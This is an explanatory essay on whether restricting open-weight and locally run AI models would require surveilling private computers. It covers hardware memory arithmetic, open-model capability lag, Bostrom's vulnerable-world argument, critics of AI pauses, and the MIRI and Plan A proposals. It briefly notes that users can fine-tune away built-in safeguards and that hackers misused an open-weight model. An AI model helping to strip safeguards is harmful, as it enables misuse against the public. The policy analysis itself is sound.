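# Does limiting local and open-weight AI require surveillance of private computers?

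## What does it mean to limit AI that runs on a private computer?

Most people use AI that runs on a company's servers, but some models are free to download, and anyone with suitable hardware can run them on a laptop, a gaming PC or a small server without going through a company. Several proposals to pause or slow AI development would restrict some of these models. Critics object that a government could enforce such a restriction only by monitoring private computers. Defenders reply that governments can leave private computers alone and instead act on large chip clusters, the developers who publish models and the websites that host them. The dispute depends partly on facts about hardware and partly on what kind of limit each side has in mind.

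### Weights, training and local use

A language model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers and a small program that computes with them. The numbers, called weights or parameters, determine what the model outputs for a given input. During training, a developer feeds the model huge quantities of text and other data and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. Inference means running the finished model to get an answer.

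Training a model takes vastly more hardware than running it. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) takes 10,000 or even 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation. A cluster of only a few GPUs can then run it. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants an international halt to frontier development, but the contrast is not in dispute. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a small amount of new data, also takes far less computation than training a model from scratch.

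An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. The standard definition of open-source AI also asks for an account of the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found that none provided this account. The weights are enough for local use, which means running a model on hardware the user controls, so that no provider sees the prompts or the outputs.

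A hosted model's weights stay on the provider's machines, and every prompt passes through those machines. The provider can therefore log or filter prompts, close users' accounts, and quickly change the model. A developer who publishes the weights gives up these controls. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, explained in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) that the developer can no longer see what users do and cannot take the weights back. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, can delete a file, but people who already have it can pass it on. The French company Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a peer-to-peer protocol in which users download files from one another's computers, so no central host could have removed it.

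Safeguards inside the model don't solve this, because users can fine-tune them away. OpenAI acknowledges in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that once the weights are out, it can neither add protections nor revoke access. Before release, it therefore fine-tuned the larger model for biological, chemical and cyber misuse to see what an attacker could achieve. On most of the biological tests, at least one existing open model already came close to the fine-tuned model's result. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, tried to remove dangerous knowledge in advance by taking cyberattack material out of the training data, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). In Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, a version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version solved 81%, and the previous model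 had solved 33.3%, so the cuts undid only a small part of one generation's progress.

The lack of a gatekeeper also attracts many users. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander describes open weights as the only way an AI can "truly be the user's property". NTIA points out that hospitals and banks can use such models without sending anyone their data.

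However, open-weight models don't always run locally. Many people run them on computers they rent from a cloud company. The model's developer isn't involved in that case, but the cloud company knows who the customer is and can switch the machine off.

### Six points where a limit can apply

A government can limit these models at any of six points between the chip factory and the user's screen.

| Point | What the rule restricts | Who must comply | Does it touch a private device? |
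|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Making and selling AI chips | Chip makers, dealers, large buyers | Only if it covers consumer graphics cards |
| Training | Training runs above a set size | Developers, data-centre operators | Not while such runs need large clusters |
| Release | Publishing weights | Developers | No |
| Distribution | Hosting and passing on weight files | Model websites, cloud companies | Only where users share files directly |
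| Possession | Keeping a copy of the weights | Anyone with a disk | Yes |
| Use | Running a model, or using it for certain tasks | Anyone with the hardware | Yes, if the model runs locally |

At the first four points, a rule can usually work through a chokepoint, a stage with so few actors that a regulator can deal with each of them. A handful of factories produce virtually all high-end AI chips, as Barnett notes, and few organisations can afford a frontier training run. Rules on training commonly apply only above a compute threshold, a set amount of computation measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

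Some cases don't fit neatly into the table. A chip rule excludes home computers only if lawmakers define "AI chip" narrowly enough to leave out gaming graphics cards. When people share weights over BitTorrent, the users are the distributors, so a rule for distributors applies to users too. A law can also restrict what people keep on their computers without routine monitoring. For example, a state could ban possession of certain weights and prosecute only when a copy turns up in some other investigation. Much of the dispute over surveillance comes from confusing restrictions on what people may keep on their computers with routine monitoring of those computers.

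### Endpoint surveillance and the monitoring of data centres

Engineers call the device at the user's end of a network an endpoint. Software on an endpoint might refuse a task without telling anyone, record what the user does, or send information about it to somebody else. Endpoint surveillance is compulsory recording or reporting of users' activity that covers people who are not suspected of wrongdoing. Antivirus software may inspect every file on a machine, but it does not meet this definition when people choose to install it and can remove it. A police search of a suspect's laptop under a warrant is compulsory, but it does not meet the definition either, because it targets one person for a stated reason.

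Monitoring data centres means inspecting the operators of industrial facilities rather than the owners of private computers. Under the regime Barnett describes, states would ban training runs above a threshold, move every cluster of AI chips above a certain size into monitored facilities, track newly made chips to ensure they go only to those facilities, and use hardware mechanisms to check that nobody is running a forbidden job. They would also restrict research that undermines the threshold. People could keep running existing models, because Barnett does not consider those catastrophically dangerous.

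That permission holds only as long as no "catastrophically dangerous" model exists. Barnett uses the term for a model that could cause a catastrophe itself, could substantially help to build a model that would, or could be modified to do either. If such a model existed, he writes, states would have to monitor inference too, and would have to find and watch "even small AI clusters" capable of running it. He thinks this might be prohibitively difficult and treats that as a reason never to train such a model. Barnett, who makes one of the leading arguments for controlling training, therefore agrees with much of what critics say would follow if that control failed. How far the monitoring would then have to reach depends on how small a machine can run the model.

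### How much memory a model needs

To run at a useful speed, a model's weights have to fit in a computer's working memory. The space they need follows from a simple formula:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Model weights are commonly stored at 16 bits per parameter. Users can round them to fewer bits, which is called quantization, and four bits has become the usual choice for home use. At four bits, a model with 120 billion parameters needs 120 billion × 4 ÷ 8 bytes, or 60 gigabytes (GB), compared with 240 GB at 16 bits, and a model with a trillion parameters needs 500 GB.

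Real files are slightly larger. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 116.83 billion parameters, and its file takes 60.8 GiB, or about 65 GB. In a breakdown by the research firm SemiAnalysis, about 114.7 billion of the parameters take 4.25 bits each, which makes 61 GB. If the remaining 2.1 billion take 16 bits each, they add another 4 GB.

The next table applies the formula to actual machines. AI Engineer's *The Desktop Frontier* (2026) gives the 32 GB for Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b* page gives the 80 GB for Nvidia's H100 data-centre chip. The laptop figure comes from *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), an article on Hugging Face's community pages.

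| Machine | Memory | Most parameters it can hold at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 gaming card | 32 GB | 64 billion |
| One H100 | 80 GB | 160 billion |
| Top MacBook Pro laptop | 128 GB | 256 billion |
| Mac Studio desktop with the most memory | 512 GB | About 1 trillion |
| Server with eight H100s | 640 GB | 1.28 trillion |

These are upper bounds, because the operating system and the text the model is working on also need memory. The text takes up more as a conversation grows.

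Two techniques have made larger models practical on home computers. The first is the mixture-of-experts design, which divides a model into many sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). All of the weights still have to fit in memory, but the chip reads only a small part of them at each step. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports that on a MacBook Pro, an older 70-billion-parameter model, which had to read about 40 GB for every token, produced 8 to 12 tokens a second, while gpt-oss-120b, with 5.1 billion parameters active at a time, produced 40 to 60. The second technique is rounding the weights more coarsely, so that they take up less memory. At four bits per parameter, DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model with 284 billion parameters, would need 142 GB and would not fit on that laptop. A developer published a version that takes 80.8 GB, or about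 2.3 bits per parameter, with some loss of quality.

A determined hobbyist can now run a model with a trillion parameters. In January 2026 Alex Cheema ran Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, a model of that size, on two linked Mac Studios at 24 tokens a second, according to the newsletter Alpha Insights. The current leader is larger, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page lists it at 2.8 trillion parameters, or 1.4 terabytes (TB) at four bits. Thunder Compute, a company that rents out GPUs, gives 1.56 TB for the previous version, which has the same number of parameters. That would fill the memory of twenty H100s. Four Mac Studios would in theory have enough memory, but they would probably run the model too slowly.

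Storing a model is much easier than running it. A 1.5 TB file fits on an ordinary external drive and can stay there for years without using power. A ban on possession would therefore cover far more people than could run the model, and looking for powerful hardware would miss most violations.

### How far behind the frontier are downloadable models?

The best open-weight models in late 2026 are Chinese, led by Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot put the model's weights on Hugging Face in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The best American open-weight model is Amazon's Ergo, released on December 1.

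Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each open-weight model, he found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on a common index. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points, was 93 days behind, and Ergo, with 323, was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights were released. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so any figure depends on the date of measurement.

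Other measurements mostly give longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found an average of four months in the first part of 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a separate Epoch index to measure the gap in hacking skills, which account for much of the worry about open weights. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months for the same skills, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. The short estimates probably understate the gap somewhat. They also leave out anything the closed laboratories have built but not released.

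Home hardware lags further behind the frontier, though the evidence for this is thinner. Epoch AI estimated that a single RTX 5090, at under $2,500, could run models that matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the true lag might be longer because developers often tune small models to do well on particular benchmarks. The group's *Open-weight models* page dates that estimate to August 2025, and small models have improved quickly since. On the scale used in *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*, the score of the best model that fits on a 128 GB MacBook Pro rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026, with no increase in the laptop's maximum memory. Qwen3.6 27B, which scored 46, takes 15 GB and would also fit on the RTX 5090.

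But the frontier has moved as well. In AI Engineer's account of a 2026 talk, Ahmad Osman forecast that one RTX 5090 would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2, then among the largest open models, in about 18 months, towards the end of 2027. He called that conservative. If GLM-5.2 trailed the closed frontier by the usual four months or so, his forecast implies that capabilities reach a gaming card nearly two years after they first appear publicly, roughly double Epoch's figure. One to two years seems a reasonable range. A rule against running Kimi K3.1 Pro would today affect mainly people who own or rent servers, but if the rule covered any model as capable, on these estimates it would begin to affect owners of gaming PCs in 2027 or 2028.

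## Why do critics say such limits lead to surveillance of everyone?

If a dangerous model can run on a gaming PC, a government that wants to prevent its misuse may have to find out what people do on gaming PCs. The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined the general form of this worry in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), where he asks what a society would have to do if some invention let almost anyone commit mass murder. He says little about AI in that paper.

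### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (partly harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom's main example is a counterfactual he calls "easy nukes". An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. He imagines that anyone could instead set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Governments couldn't keep the method secret, because physics students would rediscover it, or confiscate the materials, because glass, metal and batteries are everywhere. Bostrom expects that governments would resort to paid informants, police raids on homes and continuous digital monitoring,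 and he calls this the optimistic scenario.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means at least the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half lasting over a decade. In the default condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing illegal acts, no global body can reliably solve coordination problems between states, and people's motives vary widely. Some people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them, so the threat of punishment does not deter them.

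Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group. A short calculation shows why the number of people with access then matters so much. If *n* people can use a technology, and each independently has a probability *p* of attacking with it, the chance of at least one attack is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is one in a million, that chance is about 10% when 100,000 people have access, 63% when a million do, and over 99.99% when ten million do. Catching the attackers afterwards doesn't help if even one attack is unacceptable.

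Police would therefore have to intercept attackers beforehand. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" that could do this, in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the recordings in real time and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. Encryption would protect nobody, because the authorities could see everything people typed or had on their screens. Bostrom writes that if the cost fell to around $140 per person a year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1% of world GDP. The $140 is an assumption about future prices, and he does not estimate what an actual system would cost.

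Bostrom does not recommend any of this. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He argues that the possibility that it is true is one reason to strengthen surveillance and global governance, but he leaves open whether the reasons against are stronger. He also says that a black ball might come with only hours or days of warning, so a state might need to build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused. He concedes that such "turnkey totalitarianism" is a risk too.

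Bostrom would start with much milder practical steps. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need to own a DNA synthesis machine. Defenders of AI limits have this kind of chokepoint in mind. But he warns that such measures cover only some of the dangers and might work only for a time.

His case for surveillance also applies mainly to the danger that destruction becomes easy for individuals. He mentions AI as a possible source of a different danger, that powerful states will have strong incentives to use a technology destructively. He thinks watching citizens would do little to prevent that and might make conflict between states worse, and that the remedy would be effective global governance. Limits meant to stop individuals from misusing downloaded models therefore raise the surveillance problem much more directly than limits meant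 to stop governments and companies from racing to build stronger ones.

### Replies to Bostrom

The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), while Bostrom's paper was still a draft. He doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable and warned against relying too much on governance. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* questions whether anyone could steer technology well. It is hard to predict which inventions will do harm, dangerous technologies such as AI can also protect against other dangers, and those steering technology have motives besides improving the world. One commenter accepted all of this but replied that people can still often judge with some confidence whether a technology will raise or lower risk. Mass surveillance might also radicalise some of the people under it, and so add to the group it is meant to stop.

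These replies concern whether something like "easy nukes" is coming. They do little against the thought experiment itself, because if the glass-and-battery bomb existed, nobody would need to forecast it. The scientist Michael Nielsen links the question of whether such a technology is coming to AI. In *ASI existential risk*, he argues that superintelligence is fundamentally dangerous because it would confer power and make dangerous technologies easier to create, whether or not the AI itself escapes control. On that view, a sufficiently capable open-weight model could pose this danger by helping its owner make a black ball, even if the model were not one itself.

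### The argument applied to AI

Put in terms of models and computers, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Models that could help cause a catastrophe can run, now or soon, on hardware that ordinary people own.
2. A few of those people would misuse them, and even rare misuse would be intolerable.
3. No control further upstream, whether on chips, training, release or hosting, will keep such models away from them.
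4. Prevention therefore requires detecting misuse on the device itself.

The critics of AI limits seldom argue for all of these, and most of them concentrate on the third.

Jeremy Howard, of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, comes closest to making the full argument. His *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) responds to a white paper that proposed standards and licensing for frontier models. Howard writes that controlling the weights would fail because anyone who steals them can copy them for free. Limiting computing power would fail too, because gamers around the world could pool their graphics cards to train a model, as volunteers pooled their computers for the science projects SETI@Home and Folding@Home. He quotes the AI policy researcher Yonadav Shavit, who studied ways to verify AI training through the chips. Shavit wrote that exhaustive enforcement in hardware would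 mean policing people's use of their personal computers, which he called ethically unacceptable. Howard replies that effective control would require such policing. He concludes that only bombing data centres and "global surveillance of all computers" could ensure the compliance that the white paper calls for.

The argument depends on the word "ensure", because a regulator who could tolerate some illegal training on pooled gaming cards would not have to watch all of them. Howard finds the surveillance unacceptable and thinks most people would use powerful models to create and protect, so he argues that society should give up trying to make misuse impossible. He would regulate harmful applications and protect sensitive equipment instead. If an AI could help someone make a pathogen on a benchtop DNA printer, he writes, securing the printers would be a big job, but far smaller and less invasive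 than restricting the world's computers.

This last point shows a gap between the three premises and step 4. Even if all three are true, society might still stop the harm somewhere other than the computer, such as at the DNA printer. The conclusion follows only if those later defences would also fail, as they would in the "easy nukes" scenario.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also rely mainly on premise 3. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they use the word "nonproliferation" for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, including export controls, licences and bans on open weights. They argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and that better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering the cost. As that happens, monitoring data centres becomes less practical, and keeping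 the restrictions effective "would require increasingly draconian measures". They do not specify those measures there.

Kapoor and Narayanan are more specific in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They say governments would have to license models, restrict open weights and limit access even to capable hosted models, and might come to control which AI research people can share. They don't list monitoring of home computers, so the measures they describe fall short of surveillance. Like Howard, they would rather spend the effort on defences, which they call resilience, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA or helping hospitals and power grids find flaws in their software.

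Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that an AI pause would backfire whether some or all countries joined. If only some joined, illegal labs inside them would use hardware abroad, and enforcement would get harder as training hardware became cheaper and smaller. If every country joined, the global governance needed to enforce the pause would raise the risk of permanent tyranny. Belrose mostly left this second argument to other writers. It concerns the power of a world authority, which could be dangerous even if it never monitored private computers.

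The Substack author thedavidsj reports having played a leading role in advising the US government on AI chip export controls. The post *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* describes the author's months of looking for a technical mechanism that could detect only the excessively risky uses of AI chips and leave everyone else's privacy intact. The author concluded that there probably isn't one. This challenges premise 3 in a different way, because it implies that upstream control may work only by becoming a form of surveillance. That surveillance would cover anyone whose work runs on the controlled chips, including customers of cloud companies, but might not reach a person with an ordinary PC. The author does accept milder measures, such as some export controls and rules that require sellers to know their customers.

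In July 2026 Ramez Naam criticised Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project for the United States and China to slow AI development together and audit data centres. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) as saying that the proposals "violate at minimum the spirit of the 1st and 4th Amendments", the parts of the US Constitution that protect free speech and forbid unreasonable searches. This is a claim about political principle, and it leaves open whether a court would strike the plan down. Naam accepts that the planners want to prevent authoritarianism but calls the result a recipe for it. Scott Alexander, who worked on Plan A, replies in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that its chip rules apply to factories, buyers such as Google, and data centres. This is a good answer to fears about private computers, but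 it may not satisfy Naam, who thinks these rules already go too far.

The critics say less about the other two premises. Against the first, *All Watched Over* (2026) argues that AI systems are getting bigger and moving into ever larger data centres, whereas computers have shrunk since the 1970s. That is true of the most advanced systems, but the premise is about a fixed level of capability, which moves onto smaller machines even as those systems grow. The important question is whether any level of capability that reaches home computers is catastrophic.

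Premise 2 comes from Bostrom, and most of these critics would reject it or at least not act on it. They argue only that anyone who insists on preventing every misuse will have to accept surveillance. Barnett largely agrees, which is why he wants to stop dangerous models at the training stage.

### Necessity and expansion

Howard claims that a limit cannot work without surveillance of computers. A weaker claim is that a limit could start without this surveillance, but that governments would extend their controls once they had built them. Showing that a set of chokepoints would enforce the limit without surveillance would refute Howard's claim but not the weaker one, which is a prediction about politics.

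Kapoor and Narayanan make the weaker claim that if supporters of strong intervention can't say where they would stop, it is reasonable to expect their demands to escalate as AI capabilities advance. They ask whether supporters would restrict open-weight models, require approval for each release, or limit the movement of researchers between countries. Bostrom quotes a similar warning about compulsory cameras in people's homes that officials could switch on only with a warrant. In that warning, officials might respect the law for many years, but the system would be hard to dismantle and would be a powerful tool if the wrong people came to power.

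Kapoor and Narayanan cite three historical cases, and in two of them the controls shrank. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have criminalized distributing any bomb-making instructions on the internet, but the version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. The US government also restricted exports of encryption software, proposed compulsory backdoors and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer. Court rulings and executive action later rolled back the encryption restrictions. In the third, older case, they write, terrorism after the invention of dynamite helped to expand surveillance by the FBI. These are only three selected cases, so they don't show how often controls expand.

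Technical progress is a better reason to expect expansion in the case of AI. If a rule covers training runs above a certain size, and developers can reach the same capability with less computation every year, the rule will gradually stop covering some of the models it was written to cover. The regulator must then either lower the threshold, and so inspect more and smaller operators, or accept that some dangerous models will get through. Inspections could expand this way even if no official wanted more power. The threshold would not necessarily fall as far as home computers, because a government could decide at some point that further inspection was not worth it.

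### Are AI chips like uranium?

Supporters of chip controls often cite the control of nuclear material as a precedent. States track uranium and inspect the plants that enrich it without having to search people's homes. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that this took enormous effort, including decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. They say it was enforceable only because a bomb depends on a physical material that is hard to get, and that AI has no equivalent bottleneck.

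That is wrong about the manufacture of advanced chips. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains why so few factories can make them. The main manufacturer is TSMC in Taiwan. One key machine for high-end chips comes only from the Dutch company ASML, weighs 200 tons and costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Replicating the supply chain would probably take even an advanced country more than a decade.

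The comparison between AI chips and uranium is weaker for how they are used. In large quantities, thedavidsj writes, uranium that is not depleted has only two main uses, bombs and electricity. An inspector can check that it goes to a power station without monitoring the people who use the electricity. AI chips have many legitimate uses, so an inspector has to learn something about a job to tell whether it is forbidden. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* answers that tracking the most advanced chips would affect little else, because they are specialised, expensive (around $30,000 for an Nvidia H100) and need the power and cooling of a data centre. This is reassuring for people who play games or write letters on their own machines, but less so for a hospital that rents H100s to analyse patient records, which is closer to the case that worries thedavidsj.

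The third difference, and the most important for local AI, is that an atomic bomb contains its own fissile material, while a model does not contain the chips that trained it. A state that controls fissile material therefore controls the number of bombs, but even a perfect system for tracking advanced chips would not remove a single copy of a published model from a home computer. Physics also sets a minimum amount of material for a bomb, whereas the computation needed for a given AI capability keeps falling.

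The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* (2026) counts the nuclear record as a failure, because there were five recognised nuclear powers when states ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and four more countries have since acquired the bomb. Bostrom gives the same total of nine, but credits treaties and anti-proliferation efforts with keeping it that low. He adds that no group other than a state is believed ever to have had a nuclear weapon. That is more relevant to a dispute about private individuals than the number of nuclear states, because governments have kept the bomb from individuals for eight decades without watching every home.

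They could do so because real nukes are hard to make. Training a frontier model is also hard, since it takes scarce equipment that inspectors can find and count. Running a published model is more like "easy nukes" because people already have the ingredients at home, but so far the harm has been far smaller than the devastation Bostrom had in mind. In one serious case of misuse, according to the Washington Free Beacon, Chinese hackers used an open-weight model to break into Taiwanese government websites.

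### How capable each side expects AI to become

In comments that Mowshowitz quotes, Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, says he thinks the underlying disagreement is about how fast AI will progress and how much it will matter. In every scenario Plan A's supporters describe, superintelligence arrives by 2040 unless there is an enormous effort to stop it. Their opponents call the plan naive about human cooperation and a threat to freedom. Buterin says these opponents don't think it naive to assume that superintelligence would go well by default, and don't treat it as something that could itself concentrate power. He would side with them if he were confident that AI was a normal technology, and would be closer to Plan A if he were confident that superintelligence was coming by 2030, but he isn't confident of either.

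Buterin suggests that both sides agree in advance on events that would make them more open to a slowdown, such as a super-pandemic or unemployment above 25%. Each side should accept, because each expects to be proved right. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone could get people to keep the agreement, since people have already rushed past many supposed red lines in AI.

Naam fits Buterin's description well. He told his critics that he would change his mind if he saw evidence of a fast takeoff, combined with a risk of losing control and plausibly antisocial AI. Mowshowitz doubts that any evidence would satisfy Naam, and thinks Naam is comparing Plan A with an imaginary future in which AI races ahead and nothing goes seriously wrong.

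Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, thinks people's reactions depend less on how capable they expect AI to become than on whether they most fear AI, companies or governments taking too much power. The earlier texts partly support him. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) argues from the history of technology that the greatest risks come from the people who control it. Howard says that if AI becomes powerful enough to be a catastrophic threat, licensing could make things much worse, because only a few companies would have full access to the most powerful technology in the world. thedavidsj makes a similar argument about whoever controls the chips. Evidence that superintelligence was close would give these critics more reason to fear central control.

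## What do pause proposals ask of people's own hardware?

Two of the most detailed plans for an international slowdown are a draft agreement that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025 and Plan A, which the AI Futures Project released in July 2026. Neither would have officials look at what people do on a laptop or a gaming PC. Partly to avoid that, MIRI's agreement would restrict research, and Plan A would end the training of new open-weight models and let governments monitor the data centres where most AI runs.

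### The limits in MIRI's draft

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want the United States and China to lead a coalition that stops anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until it can be built safely. They think this may take decades. Barnett, whose case for controlling training rests on the same reasoning, is one of the paper's four authors.

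The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval, and the coalition would monitor them. Anyone could do a smaller run without approval.

The upper threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP is below what some existing models took to train. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which runs on a good laptop, took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴. Under the proposal, nobody could legally train either model again in the same way, although people who already had a copy could keep using it. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous. They also expect that, by the time any agreement starts, better algorithms will make a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP more capable than one is now.

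A further rule would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. An H100-equivalent is as much computing capacity as one Nvidia H100 chip has. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Some arithmetic shows how the hardware rule supports the training rule. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, and a real training run might achieve half of that. The largest unmonitored cluster would then reach the upper threshold in

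10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 0.5 × 10¹⁵) = 1.25 × 10⁸ seconds

or about four years. It would reach the lower threshold in about two weeks. The owner of a perfectly legal cluster could therefore carry out a run that needed approval without applying for it, and no inspector would be there to notice. This gap matters less than it would at the upper threshold, but it means that the approval rule relies partly on honesty.

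The training rules would hardly affect owners of ordinary PCs, because a gaming card a fifth as fast as an H100 would have to run for about three years to reach even the lower threshold.

### What people could still run

Sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB of memory (16 × 80 GB). A model with a trillion parameters takes 500 GB at four bits per parameter and 1 TB at eight bits, so it fits at either precision. A laptop, a gaming PC, a Mac Studio and a server with eight H100s are well under the limit, and their owners could keep running the models they have.

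The current best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, does not fit on sixteen H100s at four bits. An owner could round the weights to three bits, shrinking them to 1.05 TB with some loss of quality. Newer chips would also help, because an H100-equivalent measures computing capacity, not memory. Nvidia's H200 computes about as fast as the H100 but has 141 GB of memory, so sixteen H200s would hold 2,256 GB. A user who needed still more hardware could run the model in a monitored facility, where inspectors would first check whether the chips were running an existing model or training a new one.

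The search for hidden chips is the part of the draft that comes closest to reaching private property. Intelligence agencies and police would look for them using supply-chain records, compulsory reporting, whistleblowers, electricity consumption and challenge inspections. A large data centre would be hard to hide from all of these, but a cluster of seventeen H100s would be much easier, because the chips draw about 12 kilowatts, little more than a home charger for an electric car. Electricity records would probably not reveal the cluster, so the authorities would depend on sales records and whistleblowers.

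A government that insisted on finding every such cluster might end up searching offices and garages. But it would be looking for half a million dollars' worth of specialised equipment, which most households could not be hiding and which inspectors could recognise without reading anyone's files.

### Research restrictions as the price

Hardware limits alone would not keep inspectors away from home computers for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, so the clusters that inspectors have to watch would shrink at the same rate. If this went on, consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and watching data centres would no longer be enough. The authors are unsure whether anyone could monitor consumer computers, and they write that it is "certainly not morally desirable to do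 so".

The proposed alternative is to stop the algorithms from improving. One reason is the steady trend, but progress also sometimes comes in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2, about two years' progress at once. Regulators might have little warning of such a jump. Approaches other than deep learning, the method that all leading models use, might also need far less hardware.

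The ban would cover research that leads towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify. It would exempt narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Governments would enforce the ban by interviewing researchers, running whistleblower programmes and gathering intelligence. Inspectors would also check that approved training runs used only known methods, because an unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence of forbidden research.

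Scher and colleagues think restricting research is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They say that such restrictions are normally a bad idea and that they are not excited about these. The researchers would seriously lose freedom, because they could not work on some of the central questions in their field and the state would monitor what they did instead. The owners of hundreds of millions of computers would not face these restrictions.

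But the ban applies to an activity wherever it takes place, so someone who worked out a better training method on a gaming PC would presumably be breaking it. Interviews with known experts would not find that person. The enforcement plan works best if useful experiments need a lot of hardware or rare skills. AI systems that can do AI research weaken the second condition, because access to such a system would matter more than having the skills.

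The draft acknowledges a version of this problem. It warns, as Barnett later did, that governments would have to control inference too if a model became dangerous enough, for instance by being able to substantially automate AI development, and that this would take "more invasive measures". The draft describes its proposed agreement as technically sufficient if governments adopted it in 2025, but warns that the situation could worsen with delay. The promise to leave private computers alone also depends on early adoption.

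They also accept that governments could abuse some of the agreement's powers, including those to monitor training runs and track researchers. They argue that the present course is more dangerous, because an aligned superintelligence (one that did what its owners wanted) might put between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology in the world. They suggest narrow legal powers, multilateral control and transparency as safeguards. Anyone who doubts that superintelligence is coming will give that argument little weight, and the safeguards are only a brief list.

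### Plan A's rules for chips and open weights

Plan A is a year-by-year scenario in which the American and Chinese governments agree to slow AI down, delaying superintelligence until 2040. The AI Futures Project offers it as a recommendation, not a forecast. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text but isn't listed as an author, has described the plan's rules in two essays.

The deal depends on each country knowing where the other's AI chips are. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander explains that chip factories would sell only to licensed customers, and inspectors from both countries would check that they did. The two governments would trace existing chips through customer records and move them into licensed data centres, where each side could send auditors. The planners estimate that they could find 98.5% of the chips.

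Buyers would also have to register, accept inspections and get permission before reselling. MIRI's draft exempts small clusters, but Alexander mentions no such exemption. A hospital could keep eight H100s in its basement under MIRI's rules, but under Plan A it might have to move them to a licensed site.

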